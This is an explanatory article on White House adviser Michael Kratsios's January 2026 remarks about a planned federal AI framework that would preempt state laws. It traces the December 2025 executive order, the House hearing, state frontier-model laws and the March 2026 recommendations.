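# What Michael Kratsios said in January 2026 about the coming White House AI framework

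## Why the White House was drafting an AI law

In January 2026 the White House was drafting a national law on artificial intelligence for Congress to pass. President Donald Trump had given the job to his advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks in an executive order a month earlier. The planned law, "the framework" for short, would replace many state AI laws with one federal standard. Kratsios spoke publicly about it twice that month, at the CES technology trade show in Las Vegas on January 7 and before a House subcommittee on January 14.

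Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that develops the president's science and technology agenda and oversees its execution. In Trump's first term he was chief technology officer of the United States and ran research and engineering at the Pentagon. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the January 14 hearing, said in his introduction that Kratsios had also built, advised and invested in Silicon Valley companies (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*).

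Sacks came from the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. His title was special advisor for AI and crypto, which the press shortened to "czar", and he worked part-time. He and his firm divested more than $200 million in crypto holdings after Trump named him to the post, as Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. On March 26, 2026, less than three months after the January hearing, Reuters reported that he was stepping down to co-chair the president's advisory council on science and technology.

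The two men had already written the administration's AI strategy together, according to *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy* (McKenzie, 2026). That strategy, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, had three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It was mostly a program for federal agencies, but it also included a threat that states with "burdensome" AI laws might lose federal broadband money. Nothing had come of this by November, as Quinlan (2025) noted in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

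### Preemption, and what a president cannot do alone

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." Congress can preempt state laws expressly by stating in a statute which ones it overrides. Courts can also find that a federal law implicitly preempts a state law, for instance when nobody could obey both.

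Air travel is a good example, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023). In 1978 Congress largely deregulated domestic airlines. To keep the states from imposing their own regulations, it barred them from enacting laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". A state later tried to enforce guidelines on how airlines advertised their fares. The Supreme Court held in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) that the 1978 act preempted the guidelines because they expressly referred to fares and would probably have had a significant effect on them.

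Congress took power from the states in that case without adopting an equally full set of federal rules. So a preemptive law can regulate an industry nationally or mostly leave it alone. How much state law it displaces also depends heavily on its wording. Courts read "related to" broadly, while a law that preempts only state rules on subjects federal regulations are already "covering" displaces much less. Congress can narrow preemption further with savings clauses, known in the AI debate as carve-outs, which leave certain kinds of state law in force.

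An executive order can do none of this, because it is an instruction from the president to federal officials, not a statute. Bullock (2025) wrote in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the legal research group LawAI, that the December order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". Agencies can sometimes preempt state law through their own regulations, but generally only where Congress has given them the authority. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that the order also gave the Justice Department no new legal powers.

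Every state AI law in force the day before Trump signed his order was still in force the day after, but some coverage suggested otherwise. MeriTalk's report on Kratsios's appearance at CES said the order "blocked state AI legislation". The introduction to Arroyo's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (2025) also describes the order as "blocking" the enactment and enforcement of state rules, although the summary beneath it is accurate. The headline of Semafor's *Trump signs executive order banning states from regulating AI* (2025) makes the same mistake, but the article correctly notes that the order cannot override state laws.

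### Two failed attempts in 2025

Republicans in Congress had twice tried to preempt state AI laws before Trump issued an executive order. The first attempt was part of his tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Under the milder Senate version, states that regulated AI would only have lost access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Bullock describes the final drafts as harsher, since a state that accepted a share of the new money would also have risked its existing broadband grant. The last revision was meant to exempt state laws on children's online safety.

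State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected to the moratorium. Before dawn on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log for *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025).

The 99-1 vote probably overstates the Senate's opposition to preemption. If Tillis alone voted no, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the measure, also voted to remove it. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment, did not rule out a national law. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she welcomed the chance to work on "a new federal framework".

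The moratorium on state AI laws passed the House, but Congress never enacted it. *Kratsios Defends Federal AI Standards in House Science Committee Hearing*, an account of Kratsios's January testimony from COSSA, an association of social science organizations, wrongly describes the moratorium as a provision that "ultimately passed", perhaps because the rest of the bill became law.

In November 2025 Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led a second attempt to block state AI laws, this time through the defense bill, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Congress passes that bill every year, so lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to it. Trump backed the effort on social media, demanding "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". The administration has used "patchwork" to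 describe the variety of state AI laws ever since. Democrats objected to the effort, and so did several Republican lawmakers and governors.

On December 2, Scalise gave up on putting preemption in the defense bill. He told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it but that he was still looking for another, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) noted that even then it was unclear what the provision would have contained.

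### The December 2025 order

Trump signed his order nine days later, on December 11. The Federal Register published it as Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It has nine sections and fewer than 1,400 words.

Trump argues that fifty different state regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. He also says some states require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. He wants a "minimally burdensome national standard" and commits his administration to working with Congress on it. He says the same law should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities. Sections 3 to 7 cover what federal agencies are to do about state laws in the meantime.

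The first of these measures is lawsuits. Section 3 gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, created it on January 9, 2026, between Kratsios's two appearances. The task force had not yet sued anyone when the law firm Baker Botts published *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*.

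Trump suggested two legal arguments against state AI laws, and both may be weak. The first was that the laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. On this theory a state can violate the Constitution by burdening trade between the states, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. Bullock expects the argument to fail against the best-known state AI laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that state laws generally survive such challenges unless they deliberately favor local businesses over outsiders, and even supporters of the theory mostly accept that the AI laws do not. They prefer a 1970 test that lets a court strike down an even-handed law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. But a judge would then have to decide that a state's safety law does little for safety, and Bullock doubts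 that any federal court would overrule a legislature on that. The second argument was that existing federal regulations already preempt the state laws, but there were few federal AI regulations for them to conflict with.

Section 4 gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Trump did not define "onerous" further, except to say that the laws must conflict with the policy in section 2, a single sentence about keeping America's lead in AI through a light national framework. When asked about the definition in January, Kratsios called it "a process to be determined", according to IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation,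 NIST's role*. Commerce had still not publicly met its deadline on April 7, when Digital Health Insights (2026) reviewed the order's progress.

Section 5 ties federal funding to the list. Congress created the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program (BEAD) in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring high-speed internet to places that lacked it. An estimated share of more than $21 billion is for purposes other than building networks. A state with a law on the Commerce list loses its claim to that share, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Trump also told every federal agency to look for discretionary grants that it could withhold from such states, or release only if the state promised not to enforce the law while it received the money.

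Bullock regards this as the part of the order most likely to change what states do, even though its legality was uncertain. Congress had set a formula for dividing the broadband money and had not made AI policy a condition. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island had ruled against the Transportation Department for similarly tying its grants to cooperation on immigration enforcement. But the statute behind BEAD makes the program's decisions unusually hard to challenge. A state might also give way without any ruling, since a lawsuit could hold up its money for years. Small rural states would feel more pressure than California and New York, which can better afford to forgo the funds.

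Under Section 6, once Commerce had published its list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Under Section 7, the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. Both ideas depend on very broad readings of old statutes. The FCC regulates telecommunications, and AI is not telecommunications. As for deception, Bullock thinks Colorado's law is bad but finds nothing in it that requires a false output.

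### The instruction to Kratsios and Sacks

In section 8, Trump turned to Congress, the only body that could displace state laws wholesale. He told Kratsios and Sacks to "jointly prepare a legislative recommendation" for a uniform federal framework that preempts state AI laws in conflict with the order's policy. At the January hearing, Obernolte called this an "explicit acknowledgement" that the president could not act unilaterally. Bullock argues that voters like the idea of federal AI rules better than the idea of stopping states from making their own, so advocates of preemption had taken to calling it a "framework". The order's text gives him some support, since section 8 calls for preemption but leaves the federal rules that would replace the state laws almost entirely open.

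Trump did put some state laws off limits. The recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws" on these subjects:

- "child safety protections", a term the order does not define;
- "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms", which leaves room to propose changes to permit rules that apply to construction in general;
- "State government procurement and use of AI", or how a state buys and uses AI itself;
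- "other topics as shall be determined".

The fourth item makes the list open-ended, and Trump did not specify who would determine the other topics. Kratsios and Sacks could exempt further kinds of state law, but under their instructions they could not propose overriding the first three.

These carve-outs apply only to the order's recommendation. The task force could still sue over a state's child-safety law, and an agency could still withhold a grant because of one. Some conservative commentators thought federal officials would leave such laws alone anyway. Bullock was less sure, because "child safety" is a broad category and states could reframe many of the laws the White House disliked as child-safety laws. Congress could preempt more or less than the White House proposed.

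The child-safety carve-out was also a late addition. A draft of the order that leaked in November did not mention children. That draft criticized SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety protocols, and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as speculation. Trump signed a version without either passage. Bullock estimated that this lowered the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

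Trump set no date for the recommendation, although he had given the attorney general 30 days and the Commerce Department 90.

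## What Kratsios said on January 7 and January 14

At CES on January 7, Kratsios said the administration would deliver the framework to Congress in 2026, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Trump had signed the order less than four weeks earlier.

### Half an hour at CES

The session page, CES's *America's AI Future*, lists a half-hour "fireside chat" between Kratsios and Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association (CTA). It was in a ballroom at the Fontainebleau hotel, according to the speaker page, CES's *Michael Kratsios*. Fabrizio was a sympathetic interviewer, because CTA, which runs the trade show and represents more than 1,200 companies, wanted the law that Kratsios was drafting. A week later she co-signed a statement to the House subcommittee, the Consumer Technology Association's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026),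 which urged Congress to "enshrine the national framework".

CTA put a video of the conversation online. MeriTalk's reporter quoted Kratsios directly on the framework's aim but only paraphrased the promise to deliver it "this year". Kratsios said he hoped for a framework that was "pro-innovation" but also "looks out for America's youth and children". He said it would support the AI Action Plan's priorities and that he was working closely on it with Sacks.

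Kratsios said innovation sometimes requires the government to "take rules down" and sometimes requires it to write new ones. For example, he said, two people could build a self-driving car in a garage, but they could not sell it until the government approved. He wanted rules within two years that would put more self-driving cars on the road. That was a job for federal agencies, and he did not tie it to the framework.

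Other accounts of the talk emphasized other topics. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Science Office Outlines Strategy to Win AI Race* (2026) led with infrastructure and reported Kratsios's complaint that the cost of complying with state AI laws falls hardest on start-ups. The Washington AI Network's *U.S. Government Takes Center Stage at CES 2026* (2026) covered the same complaint, along with data centers, building permits and AI lessons in schools, but did not mention the framework. The framework was probably a small part of the half-hour talk.

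Kratsios's promise on timing was easy to keep because it gave him almost twelve months. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on March 20, about ten weeks after he spoke.

The list of aims he gave at CES was also incomplete. In February, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he described a framework that would protect children, prevent censorship, respect intellectual property, and safeguard "our workers, families, and communities". In the opening section of the December order, Trump had named all of these except workers and families.

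### Two hours before the subcommittee

The House hearing on January 14 was longer and less friendly. The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) lists Kratsios as the only witness, and Scientific American's *The White House Wants an AI Fast Lane* says it lasted roughly two hours. It was his first appearance on Capitol Hill since the order, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*. The hearing was officially about the AI Action Plan, so members also asked about chip exports, cuts at science agencies, data centers and the government's use of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

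In his written statement, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, Kratsios (2026) said little about the planned law. He wrote that American innovators would need "regulatory clarity and certainty" and that Congress and the executive branch had to provide it together. He did not mention preemption, state laws or Sacks. He then read the statement aloud almost word for word.

*AI Framework Should Be Priority for Congress, Trump Adviser Says* (2026), a Bloomberg Law story based on that one phrase, quotes it and adds that Congress "must step in" to deliver the clarity. The headline fits his answers to the members better than it fits his prepared text, in which he never asked for a framework law.

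Everything more specific came out under questioning. Lima-Strong (2026), in *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*, published a lightly edited transcript. Five members drew out nearly all of what Kratsios had to say about the framework or about AI regulation in general:

| Member | Question | Answer in brief | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte, R-California (chair) | Where should the line between federal and state regulation run? | Fifty sets of rules hurt small firms; the order puts three subjects off limits | Argument for preemption, then a recital of the order |
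| David Rouzer, R-North Carolina | Is the lack of federal preemption the main hurdle to innovation? | It is "up there"; existing agencies should regulate AI in their own fields | General policy preference |
| Mike Kennedy, R-Utah | How can Washington work with states that promote AI? | The framework should encourage states to experiment | Aim for the framework |
| George Whitesides, D-California | What do developers owe children? What about AI that improves itself? | The administration is looking for gaps in child safeguards; regulating hypothetical harms could backfire | Aim, then a general policy preference |
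| Don Beyer, D-Virginia | Will you work with us on a framework? Who decides which state laws are onerous? | Gladly; the Commerce Department | Willingness to cooperate, then a deferral |

### How firm the statements were

Kratsios's most solid answers repeated the order. When Obernolte asked where the "guardrails" around federal authority should be, Kratsios explained why he objected to a patchwork, then listed the three kinds of state law that Trump had told him not to propose preempting. He gave Beyer the same list at the end of the hearing. Those limits bound him, but anyone could have read them in the order a month earlier. He left out the loosest parts of that section, which let him propose general permitting reforms and say that unspecified "other topics" could be added to the list, and nobody asked him what those topics could be.

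Kratsios told Obernolte only that "any proposed legislation" should leave such laws alone. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported this as an assurance that the order would not affect them, which was more than he had promised.

His answer to Rouzer contained more new information but was less firm. Rouzer had asked about obstacles to innovation, not about the framework. Kratsios agreed that the lack of preemption was one obstacle, then added, unprompted, that the "most important part" of a clear regulatory environment was a "sector-specific approach", with the FDA, for example, still in charge of AI medical diagnostics. He did not say that the framework would require this approach or how a preemption law would bring it about.

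This is why reporters could fairly write that he had given few details and also that he had hinted at the framework's content. MeriTalk reported that he "shared little" about the framework at the hearing but "did hint that it will leave room for sector-specific regulation". He would not say when the framework would be ready, which state laws it would override or what federal rules would replace them, and Roll Call led with that. But he had stated a clear view of how the government should regulate AI, and he was one of the two people writing the proposal. IAPP was too cautious when it wrote that he "could see a scenario" where sector rules were viable and necessary, since he had called them the most important part.

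Kratsios said only one new thing expressly about the framework, in his answer to Kennedy. Kennedy's state, Utah, runs a regulatory sandbox for AI, which lets companies test products under relaxed rules and official supervision. Kennedy asked how the federal government could work with states like his. Kratsios replied that the administration wanted more states to do this, and "a framework that encourages that". Roll Call, MeriTalk, IAPP and Scientific American left this exchange out of their reports.

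Lima-Strong's transcript attributes this reply to Obernolte, but the speaker was almost certainly Kratsios. Kennedy had asked Kratsios the question. The reply opens with "Absolutely", as several of Kratsios's answers do, and includes his stock phrase "sensible national policy framework". The speaker also talks as one of the people creating that framework, while Obernolte was chairing the session and had used his own turn long before. The transcript has other errors. It places Nick Begich of Alaska in Alabama, and a summary at the top has "AIPAC", a pro-Israel lobbying group, in place of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. Lima-Strong advises readers to check the official audio before quoting.

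Kratsios did not mention the framework when Mike Haridopolos, a Florida Republican, gave him the rest of a five-minute turn to tell Congress "what you need from us". He instead discussed the Genesis Mission, the administration's program to speed up scientific research with AI, and asked for funding and for policies to let agencies share data. Perhaps he had nothing ready to announce or did not regard the law as his most urgent request.

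### Who decides what is "onerous"

Beyer noted that Trump's order had given Kratsios's office a part in deciding which state laws were onerous, and asked where the Constitution gave the director of OSTP the power to overrule state legislatures. Kratsios replied that he was "not actually responsible for that" and that the secretary of commerce was, "in consultation with me".

The text of the order in the Federal Register supports his answer, but he had more of a role than the answer implied, because he could influence two decisions that others would make. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had to consult four White House advisers, including Kratsios and Sacks, before publishing the list. The Justice Department's task force was to consult the same four about which state laws to challenge.

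Beyer then asked whether Kratsios would have any say in the criteria. Kratsios spoke of "a process to be determined" and repeated that the matter "sits at Commerce". IAPP took the phrase "a process to be determined" to refer to the definition of onerous laws, though strictly the question was about his own part in setting that definition. Either way, he could not tell Beyer how the department would choose the laws, with eight weeks left before the list was due.

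Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, asked a related question and also got no direct answer. She wanted to know what the order meant by "truthful outputs", which state laws must not make AI models alter, and whether the term covered only generative AI or also systems such as those that detect breast cancer. Kratsios referred her three times to a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, which he said he had not worked on. By his own description, the memo was procurement guidance for agencies. It could explain what sort of AI the government wanted to buy, but Foushee was asking which state laws the government would challenge.

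### Drafting with Sacks

Trump had put neither man in charge of the drafting. Sacks worked closely with Kratsios but did not report to him, according to a correction Fortune made to an article by Mathews (2025).

Kratsios mentioned Sacks once at the hearing, when he said the order had charged the two of them "to work to create legislation". The order called only for a "legislative recommendation". Kratsios did not explain how he and Sacks divided the work, or whether Congress should expect a draft bill or a set of proposals. The White House later sent recommendations and left Congress to write the details.

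He was equally vague about timing. He told Obernolte that he looked forward to working with Congress "over the next weeks and months" on "a viable solution", but he gave no deadline for the proposal and did not repeat his CES promise to deliver it in 2026. When Beyer offered to help write a federal framework, calling it "a plea and an offer", Kratsios said he "would love that" and looked forward to working with the whole committee, but he made no specific commitment. Beyer is a Democrat, and a preemption law would need some Democratic votes to pass the Senate under its usual rules.

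Sacks announced his departure six days after the White House published the recommendations. He had been a special government employee, a status that allows no more than 130 days of work in twelve months, and he told Bloomberg Television that he had reached the end of his time. He also said he would keep helping to advance the framework, Reuters reported. He continued to work with Kratsios, his co-chair on the president's advisory council, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026).

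Sacks kept much of his public standing without the title. In September, CBS News still called him a "top Trump adviser on AI" in the full headline of *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Later that month, Trump said he would appoint a new AI czar. Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, saw this as an attempt to repair the industry's image after weeks of bad publicity. On October 4, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The three other members named in NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) do not include Kratsios.

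## One national standard in place of state laws

Kratsios's main argument for overriding state AI laws was that they burden start-ups. He told Obernolte that he had worked at start-ups, and that people often overlook that "the deep-pocketed, large big tech companies" cope best with a patchwork of state laws, according to Lima-Strong's transcript. He said new businesses would have to find a way to comply with fifty sets of rules. Trump had made the same point in the December order.

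The argument is aimed at people who distrust the technology industry. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, told Kratsios at the same hearing that blocking state laws was "another handout to billionaire tech bros". If he is right, the state laws are what benefit those billionaires.

### The argument step by step

1. States pass AI laws that differ from one another.
2. A company that sells nationwide has to comply with each of them, and each costs money for lawyers, paperwork and changes to the product.
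3. The cost does not rise in proportion to a company's size, so large companies can pay it and start-ups struggle.
4. A patchwork therefore protects large companies from new competitors.
5. One national law would cost less to comply with and would help newcomers.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose twenty states each pass an AI law, and complying with each law costs any company $50,000 a year. A start-up has yearly revenue of $5 million, and a large company has $50 billion.

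| Invented case | Yearly cost of compliance | Share of start-up's revenue | Share of large company's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty different state laws | $1,000,000 | 20% | 0.002% |
| One national law | $50,000 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Twenty similar state laws ($50,000 for the first, $5,000 for each of the rest) | $145,000 | 2.9% | 0.0003% |
| Twenty different state laws that exempt small companies | $1,000,000, for the large company only | 0% | 0.002% |

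The first two rows illustrate Kratsios's argument. Complying with twenty different laws costs the start-up a fifth of its revenue, but costs the large company very little of its own. The other two rows show how the argument can fail. If states copy one another's laws, a company can reuse most of its paperwork, and a national law saves the start-up much less. If states exempt small companies, the start-up pays nothing, and a national law without that exemption would leave it worse off.

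The example exaggerates the gap, because a large company usually has more products to document and more users to notify. It also leaves out the option of not operating in a state, which saves the $50,000 but loses the customers there.

This argument supports having fewer laws but doesn't show that they should be lighter. A single strict national law that cost $1 million a year would hurt the start-up as much as the twenty state laws do, so Trump's demand for a "minimally burdensome" standard needs a separate defense.

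### Which companies the state laws cover

"Fifty sets of rules" was a forecast. Colorado became the first state with comprehensive AI regulation when it passed its AI Act in 2024, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). At the time of the hearing, California and New York had passed the best-known laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. State lawmakers introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's Justine Gluck said in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

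The California and New York laws mostly spare small companies. California's SB 53 covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that smaller frontier developers must still publish a "transparency report" on each model, with its release date, languages and intended uses. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It also says that no current model reaches the computing threshold, which is hard to reconcile with that count, but either way the law affects few start-ups.

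New York's law has the same two thresholds. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer must:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it;
- regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally;
- file a disclosure statement every two years;
- pay a share of what it costs the state to administer the law.

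A smaller frontier developer must publish the basic transparency report, which can be part of the model's ordinary documentation. It must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the clause that lets the attorney general seek civil penalties for violations names only large developers.

A start-up that adapts someone else's model appears to fall outside New York's law altogether, because a company must have used that much computing power itself to count as a frontier developer. Kratsios told Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, that most adoption of AI would come through smaller models tuned for specific uses, and he complained that people paid too much attention to evaluating a handful of frontier models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not regulate most of the companies he expected to spread AI through the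 economy.

The two laws have also grown more alike. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended law closely follows California's in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York adopted California's revenue threshold and cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The amended law also lets the state's new AI office accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict.

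New York's law does not fully match California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, calls some of its provisions a "marked departure" from California's. In June 2026 a similar bill was awaiting the Illinois governor's decision, with a new requirement for an independent audit of whether developers follow their own safety policies. This pattern is closest to the third row of the table, where each new law adds some cost but much less than the first.

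Colorado fits Kratsios's argument far better. Its new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. It sets no size threshold for the companies it covers, and the National Law Review points out that the legislature dropped an exemption for small businesses. The legislature also dropped a safe harbor for companies that follow recognized standards for managing AI risk.

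A three-person company that sells résumé-screening software in Colorado will have to give each customer a description of the product's intended uses, training data and known limits. It will also have to explain how a person should review the results, announce significant updates and keep records for three years. If ten other states wrote their own versions, the company would be in roughly the position Kratsios described. Colorado's legislature limited some duplication. For instance, a lender that already sends the notices required by federal credit law doesn't have to send a second set if the first covers the same information.

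Neither Kratsios nor Trump's order estimated the cost of compliance, and the state laws had produced little evidence of it. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports fears that Colorado's original act would impose significant costs and cause technology companies to avoid the state. These were predictions, since the act never took effect. Colorado's replacement and New York's RAISE Act both take effect on January 1, 2027. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but it applies to only a few very large companies, so it provides little evidence of what start-ups pay.

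The technology industry's lobbying is indirect evidence that counts somewhat against Kratsios. If state laws protected big technology companies, those companies would probably support them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53, but two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The Consumer Technology Association also wanted federal preemption. Still, large companies might oppose a law that hurts their smaller rivals more, simply because it costs them money too.

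The same committee's analysis shows that California accepts part of Kratsios's reasoning, since it did not want its cities to create a patchwork of rules either. The analysis lists an amendment to SB 53 that preempts local regulation of frontier models.

### States as laboratories

Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the full Science Committee, made the main case against preemption at the hearing. She opposed stopping the states "while we twiddle our thumbs here in Congress". She cited Justice Louis Brandeis's idea of the states as laboratories of democracy, and in her written statement she wanted them to experiment until there was a federal framework. But she also said that some California bills had gone too far, and that the governor had vetoed them with the support of the state's delegation in Congress.

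As evidence of Congress's inaction, Beyer said the bipartisan House AI task force had produced 80 proposals for legislation and Congress had passed one, the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing sexual images of people without their consent. Obernolte, who had co-led the task force, counted 89 recommendations.

Beyer agreed with Kratsios that a national standard should eventually replace state laws. He said he did not want "a Tower of Babel" in the states once there was a meaningful national framework. They disagreed about timing. Beyer wanted states to keep their laws until Congress had a replacement, partly because Congress might learn from them what works.

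Nabil (2026), a supporter of national rules, made the same objection the next day in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, a letter for the hearing record from the National Taxpayers Union Foundation. He agreed that differing state laws were a problem but warned that preemption without federal standards would remove existing obligations and put nothing in their place. He wanted Congress to set national rules for risk assessments, documentation and transparency, and to leave rules on employment, housing, health care and insurance to the states unless it clearly decided otherwise.

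Lofgren also wanted to show that the opposition extended beyond Democrats. She entered into the record a November 2025 letter to congressional leaders from a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general. By her account, they objected to "slapdash" preemption, so they might accept a more careful kind. She also quoted Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who had said that Trump's order "can't preempt state legislative action". He was right about the order, but Congress would have to pass the framework, so his objection doesn't apply to it. Better evidence of Republican opposition is a letter of March 3, 2026, in which more than 50 Republican state lawmakers urged the White House to stop trying to block state AI laws, according to *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026).

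Obernolte answered Lofgren before Kratsios did. He said nobody believed states should have no "lane" in regulating AI. In his view, Congress should go first and define which matters are interstate commerce and so belong to the federal government. On other matters, states could be the laboratories Lofgren wanted.

Under Obernolte's approach, preemption need not be all or nothing. But the objection about timing remains, because Congress had not acted first and Obernolte did not say what states should do while they waited. His test is also hard to apply because nearly all AI products cross state lines, so "interstate commerce" could cover almost everything and leave little for states to regulate.

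The states' record in 2026 gives some support to both sides of the debate over a single national standard. New York borrowed from California, Illinois legislators built on both, and Colorado replaced its most ambitious law before it took effect. That is roughly how states are supposed to serve as laboratories for policy. But Colorado took two years to replace the law, and companies spent that time preparing to comply with it.

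### Data centers and the state's own AI

Kratsios listed three items that the framework would leave to the states, and two of them had nothing to do with children. One of those two was "AI compute and data center infrastructure", as the Federal Register text puts it. Trump did not define the phrase, but it would naturally cover state laws on where companies may build data centers and how much water and electricity the centers use.

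The administration's promise to leave state and local data center laws alone was surprising, because Kratsios blamed those laws most for slowing construction. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, asked him where the worst legal bottlenecks for data centers were. Kratsios thought Congress could improve the federal environmental statutes, but said most of the bottlenecks "come down to state and local provisions". The order's exception for general permitting reforms partly reversed this concession.

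The reason may have been political, since the administration was trying to calm anger about data centers and had little to gain from overriding local zoning boards. McBride told Kratsios that countless people in Delaware were worried about data centers straining their power and water supplies. He replied that Trump wanted technology companies to pay for their own expansion, and he praised Microsoft for promising to pay the full cost of generating power for its data centers.

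The other item was a state's own purchase and use of AI. A state could refuse to buy facial recognition software for its police, or require its benefits office to test a program for errors before using it. Such rules bind the state as a customer, so a company that dislikes them can decline to sell to the state and still sell to everyone else there. They therefore fragment the market less than a law that covers every sale. A very large customer can still influence how companies design their products, but Kratsios didn't object to that.

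### Section VII of the March 2026 recommendations

The White House returned to the subject in the last of the seven sections it sent Congress on March 20. It said Congress should set one national standard and preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." Cooper and colleagues, lawyers at Jenner & Block, observed that the section did not specify what the standard should be.

Under the White House recommendations, states would keep three things:

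- the power to enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI developers and users, including laws that protect children, prevent fraud and protect consumers;
- zoning laws and other authority over where AI infrastructure goes;
- rules for their own use of AI, including in policing and public schools.

The third item spells out what Kratsios said in January. The second is narrower. He had mentioned computing and data infrastructure as a whole, but the March text protects only decisions about where to put it, and does not clearly protect a state law on how much water a data center may use once built. On electricity, the White House asked Congress itself to make sure new data centers do not raise household bills.

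The first item is new, and it changes which kind of state law is protected. Trump's December list protected state AI laws on certain subjects, while the March list mostly protects general laws that apply whether or not AI is involved. A state could prosecute an AI company under its ordinary fraud statute, but a fraud law written specifically for chatbots might not be protected.

The White House also listed three things that states should not be able to do, none of which Kratsios had mentioned in January.

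States could not regulate the development of AI, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. This is the broadest of the three limits and would probably end SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It has little to do with start-ups, which the recommendations never mention, although they propose grants and tax incentives to help small businesses adopt AI. Kratsios had defended preemption as a way to help small companies against large ones, but this limit would mainly free the largest developers from state oversight.

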